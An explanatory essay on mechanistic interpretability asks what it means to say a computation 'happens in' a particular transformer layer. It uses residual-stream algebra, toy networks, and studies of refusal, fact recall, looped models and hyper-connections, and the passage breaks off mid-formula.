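# Is It Meaningful to Ask Which Layer a Neural Network Computation Happens In?

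## What a layer is in a transformer

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a neural network computes by examining its activations and weights as well as its inputs and outputs. They often assign a computation to a particular layer, saying for example that a language model recalls a fact at layer 15 or detects a harmful request at layer 9. Whether such statements mean anything depends on what a layer is, and in the transformers behind today's language models, a layer is less self-contained than the word suggests.

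A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers; GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96. Each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between token positions, so the vector at "it" can receive information from the noun that "it" refers to. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) sublayer works on each position separately. It multiplies the incoming vector by a weight matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The entries between the two multiplications are the neurons.

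### The residual stream

A sublayer does not replace the vector that comes in. It computes a new vector and adds it to the old one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum at each token position the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: the stream does no processing of its own, and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back. Write $h_0$ for the embedding and $h_k$ for the stream after layer $k$. Then layer $k$ does this:

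$$a_k = \mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}), \qquad h'_k = h_{k-1} + a_k$$

$$m_k = \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k), \qquad h_k = h'_k + m_k$$

The attention sublayer also draws on the streams at earlier token positions, which the notation hides. Real models rescale the vector before each sublayer, too, a step known as normalisation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, leave it out of their equations, as most treatments do. Substituting each line into the next gives the stream at any later layer as one long sum:

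$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

After the last layer of a 96-layer model, the vector is the sum of 193 terms: the embedding and two vectors from each layer. The model multiplies this vector by one more matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) use this sum to split each score into a direct contribution from every sublayer.

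Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that this happens. Some MLP neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, so they pick up a piece of information and add its negative to the sum.

### Features, directions and superposition

The architecture gives no special meaning to the individual coordinates of the residual stream, so researchers look for features instead. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is Python code", and researchers usually assume that it corresponds to a direction in activation space. A layer writes the feature by adding a vector that points in that direction. A later layer reads it by taking a dot product, which measures how far the stream points that way. The meaning of "feature" is not quite settled. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*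 (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses it for the property of the input, while Barez and colleagues use it for the structure in activation space. Barez and colleagues also list cases in which a single direction describes the representation badly, and they treat the assumption as a useful approximation.

A space of $d$ dimensions can hold at most $d$ directions at right angles to one another. Elhage and colleagues note that one MLP sublayer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. The proposed explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than the stream has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

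*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes a very small network trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

The corners are labelled A to E in order, each 72 degrees from the next. If only A is present, at strength 1, a reading along A gives 1, but a reading along B gives 0.31 and one along C gives −0.81, even though both are absent. A non-linear step that ignores negative and small values removes these false readings. But if A and C are both present at strength 1, their sum points exactly along B. The reading for B is then 0.62 and the readings for A and C are 0.19 each, so the sum looks like a faint B. Superposition is useful only because such coincidences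 are rare when features are rare, which is why, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), rare features are the easiest to pack together. This is easy to verify in toy networks, but Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis for large language models.

### What the sum leaves out

Suppose that two layers write into the same plane. Layer 4 adds (1, 2) and layer 9 adds (2, −1), so the stream holds (3, 1). The stream would also hold (3, 1) if layer 4 had added (3, 0) and layer 9 had added (0, 1). Layer 10 would do the same thing in both cases, because the total is all it receives at this token position. Luo, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention Residuals*, write that features from many layers back are "still present in the sum, but are no longer individually addressable". Layer 30, for example, cannot read layer 3's vector separately, because it receives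 that vector summed with the additions of the 26 layers in between.

Software can log all 193 terms while the model runs, so a researcher has information that is unavailable to layer 30. The log shows which sublayer added each vector, but not which layer performed a computation. Layer 9 may have added its vector only because of something layer 4 had written, or the two may each have supplied part of one feature's direction (cross-layer superposition, if their neurons jointly compute the feature as one wide layer would). A vector's length is also a poor guide. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains that the stream grows in magnitude with depth, so any one layer's share of it shrinks. After normalisation, a vector of a given length contributes less at layer 80 than at layer 8.

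Some of the newest models no longer use a plain sum of sublayer outputs. Kimi K3, a very large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 93 layers according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. It retrieves earlier representations selectively "rather than accumulating them uniformly" (Kimi, 2026), with each sublayer taking a learned, weighted mixture of earlier outputs. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a block version of this scheme, which saves memory by grouping the outputs of neighbouring sublayers into summaries. The mixing weights show how heavily a sublayer draws on each earlier output or, in the block version, on each block, which a plain sum does not show. The Chinese lab DeepSeek instead widened the stream into several parallel ones (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and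 do not carry over directly to such models.

Four of those methods come up again and again in claims about layers:

- A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as the tense of a verb, from a model's activations.
- Ablation removes or overwrites a component's contribution to see what is lost.
- Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes; causal tracing, a well-known way of searching for where a model recalls a fact, is a version of it.
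- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that rebuilds the activations of one layer from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each dictionary entry, or latent, is an estimate of a feature.

### Additive but not linear

Elhage and colleagues wrote that the residual stream has a "deeply linear structure". John Hewitt, a computer scientist at Columbia University, accepts in a short note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, that the stream is a sum of sublayer outputs. But he argues that removing a layer's contribution or adding a new vector can change other terms in the sum.

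Add a vector $v$ to the stream after layer $q$. If the stream were linear in that change, every later state would be the old state plus $v$, or plus some simple function of $v$. What actually comes out is

$$\tilde h_\ell = h_\ell + v + \sum_{k=q+1}^{\ell} (\Delta a_k + \Delta m_k)$$

where $\Delta a_k$ and $\Delta m_k$ are the differences between what layer $k$ writes now and what it wrote before. Every layer after $q$ receives a different input and may write something different. A single neuron shows why these differences follow no simple rule. Suppose the neuron adds to the second coordinate whatever amount the first coordinate has above 1. With the stream at (0.5, 0) it adds nothing. Add $v$ = (1, 0) and the stream ends at (1.5, 0.5). Add twice as much and it ends at (2.5, 1.5). Doubling the push has tripled the side effect. In a real model the non-linear functions in the MLPs and the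 normalisation steps do most of the damage, by Hewitt's account, and attention adds to it by drawing on other token positions.

The note's second argument is against the word "linear". In a network with no residual stream, each layer's output replaces the previous one. The network's state is still a weighted sum of all layer outputs so far, with weight 1 on the latest and 0 on the others. If being such a sum is enough to make a network deeply linear, then every network is deeply linear.

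Part of the disagreement is about what one holds fixed. Elhage and colleagues set normalisation aside because, up to a scaling factor, it merges into the neighbouring weights. On a single run that factor is a fixed number and the long sum is exact, but if the stream changes, so does the factor. A commenter on *The residual expansion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, made the related point that one can split the stream into the outputs of all previous components, but not further into a sum over separate paths through the network, because the components are non-linear.

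The correction does weaken layer claims. If layer 9 wrote $v$, it does not follow that removing layer 9 would leave the final state short by $v$ and otherwise the same. Layer 9's full effect includes everything that later layers did differently because of it, and the sum alone does not show that. The record of what each layer wrote is still accurate, however, and experiments remain valid. Hewitt grants that adding vectors to the stream often changes a model's behaviour in the intended way, perhaps because training with residual connections favours functions through which additions pass smoothly. For small enough changes there is also a mathematical reason, which is that the effect on the final layer is linear to first order. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, relies on this fact. Researchers usually make larger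 changes, and they have to test how far the linear approximation holds for each layer and model.

### Three claims about refusal

Chat models learn in training to refuse harmful requests, and several groups have tried to say at which layer this happens.

In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), researchers patched activations to remove the harmful content of a request at one layer at a time. In a Llama model, this lowered refusal at layers 8, 12 and 14. At layer 16 the effect was indistinguishable from zero (−0.014), and they concluded that "the refusal decision crystallizes before layer 16". In OLMo, another open model, the same patch still had a large effect at layer 16 (−0.62), so the decision there is settled at layer 16 or later. However, patching harmful content into the Llama model at layer 16 still raised refusal by 0.142, which is odd if the decision had already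 been made.

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports a later layer for a different model, the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the stream at a middle layer to see which token ranks first. Across 17 refusals, "sorry" never ranked first at layer 18, but it did in 14 of them at layer 22 and in all 17 by layer 23. The researchers warn that this locates the words of the refusal and "does not identify a causal refusal decision point".

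The third claim locates refusal at two different depths. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines a multilingual model whose output layer is layer 18. Harmful and harmless requests are furthest apart at layer 9. The change in the stream that accompanies refusal keeps growing with depth, from a length of 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18, and is nearly perpendicular to the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. Some of that growth may only reflect the general growth of the stream with depth, but the angle does not depend on length. Adding the harm direction at layer 10 made refusal words more likely for about two layers, but the effect had vanished by the output. "The layer where refusal happens" could therefore mean layer 9, where someone would look to catch harmful requests in this model, or a layer near 18, where someone would look to see the refusal being written.

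## Five things that "happens in a layer" can mean

The refusal studies named different layers partly because they ran different tests, and "refusal happens in layer $k$" could summarise what any of them found. For a given result, such as the value of a feature at one token position, the phrase has at least five meanings:

- Readable: a probe of a stated kind can recover the result from the stream just after layer $k$.
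- Written: the vector that layer $k$ adds to the stream has a component along the result's direction.
- Needed: removing what layer $k$ adds destroys the result, or the behaviour that depends on it.
- Used: layer $k$ writes something different when the result changes in its input and everything else stays the same.
- Editable: some change to layer $k$'s weights changes the result, or the behaviour that depends on it.

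Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, grade claims about features on a comparable six-level scale. Near the bottom, a decoder can recover the feature from the activations. Further up, intervening on the feature changes the model's behaviour as the claim predicts. At the top, the explanation predicts the outcomes of experiments that played no part in constructing it. Shi and colleagues warn that one level does not always imply the next, and the same is true of the five meanings here.

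### A network with four layers

A network small enough to work through by hand shows how far the meanings can come apart. Its stream holds two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, and a direction $c$ along which it starts at 0. Layers 1 and 2 do the same thing: each reads $a$ and $b$ and adds $0.5\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ to $c$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest alone. Layer 3 adds nothing. Layer 4 reads $c$ and produces the output:

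$$c_1 = 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1), \qquad c_2 = c_1 + 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1), \qquad c_3 = c_2$$

$$\text{output} = \mathrm{ReLU}(c_3 - 0.4)$$

The network detects whether its inputs $a$ and $b$ are both 1. If they are, $c$ is 0.5 after layer 1 and 1 after layer 2, and the output is 0.6. Otherwise, $c$ and the output stay at 0.

A probe along $c$ can distinguish the cases after layer 1, although $c$ reaches its full value only after layer 2. A log of the additions shows 0.5 from layer 1, 0.5 from layer 2 and nothing from layer 3. Removing layer 1 leaves $c$ at 0.5 and reduces the output from 0.6 to 0.1, a loss of 83%. Removing layer 2 instead has the same effect. These losses can't be read as each layer's share of the output, because they sum to 167%. Removing either layer lowers the output by 0.5, but the full output is only 0.6, since the threshold of 0.4 is subtracted from $c$.

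Only layer 4 uses $c$, since layers 1 and 2 use only $a$ and $b$. But if someone rewrites layer 3 to subtract the value at $c$, the output becomes 0 for all inputs. So someone can edit the behaviour at a layer that had no part in producing it.

| Layer | Readable along $c$ afterwards | Written to $c$ | Output lost on removal | Uses $c$ | Editable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes, at half strength | 0.5 | 83% | no | yes |
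| 2 | yes | 0.5 | 83% | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | 0 | 0% | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | 0 | 100% | yes | yes |

All the entries (for $a=b=1$) are correct, and every part of the network is visible. Someone who still asks which layer "really" detects the two 1s would have to say what further fact they want to know.

### What a probe leaves open

A result stays readable after the network has computed it. In the small network, $c$ is as easy to read after layer 3 as after layer 2, because nothing has cancelled it. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar hypothetical example, in which two features persist through five layers and two of those layers combine them into a third feature. Researchers who trained a separate dictionary on each layer would find 13 features where there are three.

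A result can also be readable before the network computes it. The inputs are both 1 exactly when $a+b$ exceeds 1.5, so a linear classifier with no restriction on its direction can detect "both are 1" in the raw input. A probe that must predict the value 0 or 1 with a linear formula explains only two thirds of the variance there, so the definition has to specify the kind of probe. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Hänni and colleagues (2024) that suitable random one-layer MLPs also make the AND of every pair of inputs readable, with an error that shrinks as the layer gets wider. A successful probe for an AND is therefore no evidence that training produced it or that the model uses it.

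In real models, probes often succeed for reasons unrelated to the computation. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares a spatial task with a logical one in Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both text and images. A probe on the full activations could tell the tasks apart at every layer because one task used words like "left" and the other used words like "true". A stricter probe, limited to one axis, narrowed the region to layers 0 to 15. Only an intervention along that axis singled out layer 5, where the effect was largest. In BAGEL, another model, the probe picked out a particular region, but interventions along the axis had no effect.

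A model may also compute a property without using it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies two-layer models that process nested brackets. Probes could read the nesting depth early on, but removing the directions they relied on had almost no effect on performance. Masking the single attention link to the most recent unclosed bracket made performance collapse. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) separates the features a probe relies on into those the model also relies on and those only the probe uses. Removing the shared features flipped the model's output much more often than removing the same number of random features. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour.

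### What the log and the ablation leave open

The log of the small network would look the same if layer 2 ignored $a$ and $b$ and doubled the value at $c$. We also have to choose a direction before we can say that a layer writes along it, and in a real model that direction is usually an estimate.

Ablation results depend on what counts as a loss and on what replaces the removed layer. In the small network, removing layer 1 cuts the output from 0.6 to 0.1, a loss of 83%. If all that matters is whether the output is above 0, removing either layer alone changes nothing, yet the network fails if both are removed. Many researchers replace a layer's contribution with its average instead of with zero. Layer 1 adds 0.5 for only one of the four possible inputs, so its average is 0.125. With that average in place, $c$ is 0.625 and the output is 0.225, so the loss is 62.5% instead of 83%.

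In language models, later layers can partly make up for a missing one, which *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls self-repair. A small drop in performance after ablation may therefore mean that the layer did little, or that other layers did more once it was gone.

### What patching leaves open

The usual test of use is activation patching. Run the small network with $a=1$ and $b=0$, so that the output is 0. Partway through, copy in something from the run where both inputs are 1, and measure how much of the difference in output this recovers:

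$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{original}}{\text{source} - \text{original}}$$

Copying $c$ alone after layer 1 sets it to 0.5. Because $b$ is still 0, layer 2 adds nothing, so the output is 0.1 and the recovery is 17%. Copying $c$ alone after layer 2 recovers 100%. Copying the whole stream recovers 100% at either point, because after layer 1 the copy includes $b=1$ and layer 2 then adds its half. Copying the whole stream before layer 1 would also recover 100%, because that is the same as changing the input.

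Patching $c$ alone shows where the result is complete, but only if one already knows the direction $c$. Patching the whole stream does not require knowing the direction, but in this network it does not distinguish one depth from another. Neither patch identifies the layer that uses $c$, since patching after layer 2 recovers everything even though the next layer, layer 3, ignores $c$. Finding the layer that uses $c$ requires changing what a single layer receives and leaving the rest of the run alone.

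Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, applied the same recovery formula to Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. They generated 28 conversations about planning a study, between speakers at four levels of expertise, from high-school student to professor. No speaker stated any credentials, so the model had to infer its partner's expertise. Just before the model's reply, a probe at layer 8 could identify the partner's level with 79% accuracy (chance is 25%). By layer 40, the probe was close to chance. Patching showed nearly the opposite pattern. Adding the difference between a more and a less expert partner to the stream at layer 8 produced a recovery of 0.01 at the last layer, while adding it at layer 36 produced a recovery of 0.86.

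Okamoto and Sarti conclude that the information is readable in early layers and used in late ones. The gap is large, but part of it may come from the method. They added a difference measured at a single token position, so after a patch at layer 8 the later layers could still draw on the partner's unchanged messages at earlier positions, whereas a late patch left few layers to undo it. Their measure of recovery also relies on a probe at the last layer, where partner expertise is barely decodable. Two checks that don't involve that probe support their conclusion. Early patches hardly moved the final activations, and late patches changed about one in three of the model's top five candidate tokens. All of this evidence comes from one model and from conversations that a version of the same model wrote.

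The edit of layer 3 showed the limits of the fifth test. A successful edit shows that a layer can change the result, which is true of any layer that runs before the result takes effect. Editing experiments on real models have had the same problem.

The tests do sometimes agree. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) looks for the parts of a model that handle preferences between sooner and later rewards, using probing, two attribution methods and two patching experiments. Four of the five methods placed everything they found in layers 17 to 35. The fifth largely matched them but added a group of MLP sublayers at layers 8 to 11. All the methods except probing highlighted attention at layer 24. Agreement on a single layer is stronger evidence than agreement on a band of 19, especially when it comes from four methods with different weaknesses. *Locate,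 Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of these kinds of methods, rates interventions as the best support for causal claims but notes that patching can introduce artefacts.

### The argument from free placement

The five meanings make a layer claim precise for one network. A more general objection says that layers are the wrong thing to ask about, because nothing in a task requires a particular layer:

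1. A task fixes only which steps must come before which.
2. A network with more layers than steps can place some of the steps at several depths.
3. So the task does not fix the layer at which a step happens.

The clearest support for the premise about order comes from building transformers by hand. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are in RASP, a language from *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) whose operations correspond to what attention and MLP sublayers can do. The compiler must assign each operation to a layer. Each operation has to come after the ones it depends on, and attention and MLP sublayers have to alternate. Within those limits, the compiler uses rules of thumb to choose where each operation goes, aiming for a small model. By convention, *Thinking Like Transformers* puts an operation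 that acts on each token position separately in the earliest layer where everything it depends on is available, though a later layer would often work equally well.

One of the compiled programs computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. It needs an MLP sublayer to mark each x and then an attention sublayer to average the marks. Since a transformer layer starts with attention and ends with an MLP, the compiled model has two layers, and its first and last sublayers do nothing. The program would work just as well with more idle sublayers.

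The freedom in placing the steps depends on the number of spare layers. If each step takes one layer, a chain of $s$ steps fits into $n$ layers in $\binom{n}{s}$ ways. The small network has two steps, detecting that both inputs are 1 and applying the threshold. These fit into four layers in 6 ways and into 96 layers in 4,560 ways. A chain of four steps fits into four layers in only one way, so the task fixes the layer of every step.

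This count assumes that each step stays in one layer, and the small network already breaks that rule. Lindsey and colleagues point out that consecutive layers of a transformer are "almost parallel branches", except that the earlier one can influence the later. One step can therefore be split between them, and they think this may be quite natural when a model has more layers than the computation has steps. The split need not be equal. Let layer 1 write 0.3 and layer 2 write 0.7, and the network gives the same output as before on every input. But now removing layer 1 costs 50% of the output and removing layer 2 costs 100%. Two networks that no test on inputs and outputs could tell apart thus disagree about which layer matters more. (Whether real models share features between layers in this way is a separate, empirical question.)

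Some evidence also comes from comparing training runs. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) examined nine versions of each of four small Pythia language models, with only the random seed differing between versions of the same model. Trott looked for attention heads that attend to the previous token, which are simple and useful enough that every model should develop some. They appeared at nearly the same time in each version, after roughly 1,000 training steps, but their location varied more. In the smallest model, the strongest ones formed in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Trott identified the heads by where they attend and did not test what the models do with them.

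This freedom is modest, since the heads moved by one layer and, across all the models, later layers attended less to the previous token than earlier ones. The argument shows that the task permits many placements, but not that training is equally likely to produce each of them. For instance, an intermediate result written very early has to stay in a crowded residual stream until a later layer reads it, which may be a reason to compute it later.

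### The reply from trained weights

One reply is that researchers study a particular trained network, not a task in the abstract. The network's weights determine what each layer writes on a given input. In the small network, layer 1 adds 0.5 to $c$ when both inputs are 1. This is true even though a different network could have computed the same function with layer 1 idle.

The reply succeeds for claims about one network, but it does not support extending them to other networks, as many layer claims in the literature seem to invite readers to do. Trott draws the same distinction between describing one model and generalising to others. Finding that a model recalls facts at layer 15 is little evidence that the same model trained from another seed does so too, unless something besides the task pushes both towards layer 15. Claims about order are safer to generalise. In a well-known circuit for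 continuing repeated text, one attention head attends to the previous token and another, in a later layer, relies on the first head's result. The layer numbers may change from model to model, but any model that uses this circuit has to keep the order.

Even for a single network, the reply is about what each layer writes. It doesn't show that the layer that writes a result is also the one the network needs or the one that uses the result. In some architectures, it is also less clear what "each layer" refers to.

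### When one layer runs many times

A looped model runs the same stack of layers several times, and each pass continues from the residual stream the previous pass produced. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) calls each run of a layer a virtual layer, so a two-layer stack that runs eight times has 16 virtual layers. "Layer 2" can then mean a set of weights or a point in the sequence of runs.

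Layers 1 and 2 of the small network do identical work, so one could build them as a single layer that runs twice. The stream would go through the same states. Skipping one run would still reduce the output by 83%, but deleting the layer's weights would remove both runs and reduce the output to zero. An edit to the weights would also affect both runs, so changing the factor from 0.5 to 0.25 would take $c$ from 1 to 0.5 and the output from 0.6 to 0.1. The readable, written and used meanings therefore apply to a run, while the editable meaning applies to the weights. "Needed" could apply to either, so a researcher has to say whether the ablation skips a run or deletes a layer.

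If every pass did the same work, one could still say what each set of weights does. Blayney and colleagues found something close to this when they studied four looped language models. In three of them, the stream after each layer settled into a fixed state over successive passes. Attention patterns also became nearly the same from pass to pass, and each pass often went through stages like those an ordinary model goes through over its whole depth.

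Other looped models behave less regularly. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained small looped models to follow an eight-step path through a graph. Some passes moved the predicted answer forward by one node and others by two, although every pass used the same weights. The researchers then froze one of these models and trained a simple linear adjustment to the stream just before one extra pass. The extra pass moved the answer forward by one node in 48.2% of cases without the adjustment and 99.6% with it. A different adjustment made the same pass move the answer forward by two nodes in 98.2% of cases. The adjustment treats each token separately, so it couldn't look anything up in the graph, and the frozen layers must have done the lookup. Copying attention patterns from adjusted runs into unadjusted ones reproduced some of the effect, raising one-node accuracy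 from 39.2% to 61.6% on average across three models.

The reply that appeals to trained weights therefore needs a small correction. A layer's weights fix the rule for computing what it adds to the stream, so what it adds depends on the incoming stream. This is also true of an ordinary model, but there each layer runs once per token, so a researcher can average over many inputs and report what the layer usually adds. In a looped model, a layer runs several times per token, so such an average may mix different steps of a single computation.

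Reusing weights also makes layers awkward to count. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) compares models that perform the same number of layer runs but have different numbers of distinct layers. A set of layers that runs $r$ times has roughly the capacity of $r^{0.46}$ separate sets, so a set that runs four times has the capacity of about 1.9. Position still matters when weights are reused. In *From Growing to Looping* (2026), swapping a single layer harmed a fully looped model more than the other models.

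### When there are several streams

Hyper-connections keep separate weights for each layer but change what the layers write to. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, proposed the parallel streams that *DeepSeek-V4* uses, in a modified form, in a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. *mHC* (2025), which introduced that form, tested it with four streams. If $X_\ell$ holds one stream in each row, a sublayer $F_\ell$ acts as follows:

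$$X_{\ell+1} = B_\ell X_\ell + C_\ell\, F_\ell(A_\ell X_\ell)$$

$A_\ell$ blends the streams into one input vector, $C_\ell$ distributes the sublayer's output over the streams, and $B_\ell$ mixes the streams with one another. The model recomputes all three for each token. With a single stream and all three set to 1, the equation is the ordinary running sum.

In DeepSeek's version, the rows and columns of $B_\ell$ each sum to 1, at least approximately. Mixing can then move content between streams but cannot change their total. Adding up the rows of the equation gives

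$$\text{total}_{\ell+1} = \text{total}_\ell + (\text{sum of } C_\ell)\cdot F_\ell(A_\ell X_\ell)$$

so the total is still a running sum, and one can still log what each sublayer adds to it. The trouble is that sublayers don't read the total. Suppose that the small network has two streams, that $c$ is 1 in the first and 0 in the second, and that layer 4 reads only the first. The output is 0.6. Now let the mixing step at layer 3 average the two streams. Each holds 0.5, layer 4 finds 0.5, and the output falls to 0.1. Layer 3 has still written nothing, and the total is unchanged. A complete account of such a model has to treat the mixing steps as components in their own right.

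An ablation has to specify a stream as well as a layer. *Ablate and Rescue* sets two streams to zero at some layer, measures how far the model's predictions shift, and then restores one stream to see how much of the shift that reverses. The two streams are redundant if restoring either one reverses nearly all of the shift, but they hold different parts of what the model needs if restoring each one reverses only a little.

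The model even learns the order of its layers. Zhu and colleagues show that two consecutive layers run in sequence under one setting of the connections, and side by side on the same input under another, so that the later layer cannot use the earlier one's output. Since the connections can vary by token, layer 8 may follow layer 7 for one token and run in parallel with it for the next. A task still fixes which steps come first, but the layer numbers no longer guarantee that order.

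Trained models may not use much of this freedom. Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, examined small language models with four streams. After the first few layers the streams mixed little, and one stream supplied most of what the layers read and received most of what they wrote. When the researchers switched off the mixing at five out of every six places, the medium-sized model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell slightly on ordinary web text, from 26.22 to 25.93. The larger model was almost unaffected on that text, but its perplexity on one other test set rose from 50.95 to 55.15. For most purposes these models came close to having a single stream, so the ordinary definitions would nearly apply. Alimaskina and colleagues suspect that this happens partly because the streams start out as identical copies. When the researchers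 gave each copy a slightly different scaling at the start, which the model could then adjust, activity spread more evenly across the streams.

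## Features that several layers write together

In the small network, layers 1 and 2 share one step because their weights are set up that way. Training could produce the same arrangement in a language model. Lindsey and colleagues use the term "cross-layer superposition" for cases where the neurons of several layers jointly represent features. They argue that it should be expected because so little separates one layer from the next.

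Take two consecutive layers and leave out attention, normalisation and biases. If $M_k$ is the function that the MLP of layer $k$ computes, the stream after both layers is

$$h_2 = h_0 + M_1(h_0) + M_2\big(h_0 + M_1(h_0)\big)$$

Suppose that layer 1's addition hardly affects the neurons of layer 2. Then the last term is close to $M_2(h_0)$. With input weights $U_k$, output weights $V_k$ and non-linear function $\varphi$, the two additions come to

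$$V_1\,\varphi(U_1 h_0) + V_2\,\varphi(U_2 h_0) = \begin{bmatrix} V_1 & V_2 \end{bmatrix} \varphi\!\left(\begin{bmatrix} U_1 \\ U_2 \end{bmatrix} h_0\right)$$

The right-hand side is a single MLP with twice as many neurons, so to the extent that the approximation holds, the boundary between the two layers doesn't affect what the network computes.

A wide layer of this kind can hold features in superposition, and some of those features may belong to neither of the original layers. Suppose layer 1 has one neuron, which fires when feature A or feature C is present, and layer 2 has one neuron, which fires for B or C. The first neuron writes along a direction $u$ and the second along a perpendicular direction $v$. The stream then gains $u$ for A, $v$ for B and $u+v$ for C, so two neurons represent three features. A later layer can detect C by adding its readings along $u$ and $v$ and subtracting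 1. As with the five features in the pentagon, this works only if A and B rarely occur together, because the stream also gains $u+v$ when they do.

In this example it is hard to say which layer writes C. Layer 1 adds the same vector for C as for A, and layer 2 adds the same vector for C as for B. A dictionary trained on either layer's output alone could not have a latent for C. In the small network, by contrast, layer 1 on its own already wrote the result at half strength.

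### Four ways to appear at several layers

A feature may be present at many layers for other reasons. It may persist because nothing has cancelled it. A later layer may amplify it by reading the feature and adding more of it. Or its direction may drift, as later layers remove some of the feature along the old direction and add it along a new one. The table shows a feature at four layers in each case, always measured along the direction in which layer 1 wrote it.

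| Case | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 | After layer 4 | What layers 2 to 4 do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | nothing |
| Joint writing | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | each computes a quarter from the original inputs |
| Amplification | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | each reads the feature and adds 0.25 more |
| Drift | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | each turns the feature by 30 degrees |

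Joint writing and amplification produce the same readings and, as in the small network, the same logs, so they differ only under intervention. If someone sets the feature to 0 after layer 1, joint writing still brings it to 0.75, because layers 2 to 4 work from the original inputs. With amplification, the feature stays at 0 because the later layers have nothing to amplify. Joint writing is therefore one step spread over four layers, while amplification is a sequence in which layer 1 has to come first.

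Drift misleads in a different way, because a probe trained after layer 1 can no longer detect the feature by layer 4, even though the feature keeps its full strength throughout. Real features can do several of these things at once.

### Looking up an athlete's sport

In 2023, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind published *Fact Finding*, a series of posts that made an early attempt to observe several layers working together on one step in a real language model. They studied how Pythia-2.8B, an open model, recalls which sport an athlete plays. They used 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%.

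The task requires a non-linear step. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but we can't infer from this that someone called Michael Duncan did. The model therefore has to respond to a combination of name tokens, much as the small network responds when two inputs are both 1.

The team reduced this recall to three stages by removing parts of the model. Attention in layers 0 and 1 combines the name tokens at the position of the last one. The MLPs of layers 2 to 6 turn the result into a representation from which a linear classifier can read the sport. Attention heads in later layers, especially one in layer 16, carry the sport to the position where the model has to answer. Replacing the attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their averages impaired the lookup only slightly. The circuit still gave the right sport for 85% of the athletes when the team also replaced the full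 prompt with just the name.

The band's upper end is somewhat arbitrary. According to Google DeepMind, almost any layer from 4 to 15 could have been the endpoint, because the circuit's match with the full model improved fairly continuously as the team included more layers. Accuracy eventually reached 94%.

The simplest proposal for how the five MLPs divide the work was that they act in parallel, with each important neuron detecting a combination of name tokens by itself and writing the facts that go with it. This would be a pure form of cross-layer superposition, and the connections between the five MLPs wouldn't matter. To test this, Google DeepMind replaced what the earlier MLP in each pair passes to the later one with its average, leaving the path from the earlier MLP to the attention heads intact. Performance dropped significantly, especially for connections that start at layer 2.

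There is a loophole. Layer 2 might do something trivial to every name, such as doubling the vector for the surname, and the later layers might have adapted to that. Cutting the connection would then do harm even though layer 2 had computed nothing of interest. A second experiment makes this less likely. For a neuron with average activation $n$, the team calculated

$$\text{excess} = n(\text{Michael Jordan}) - n(\text{Michael, other surname}) - n(\text{other first name, Jordan}) + n(\text{neither})$$

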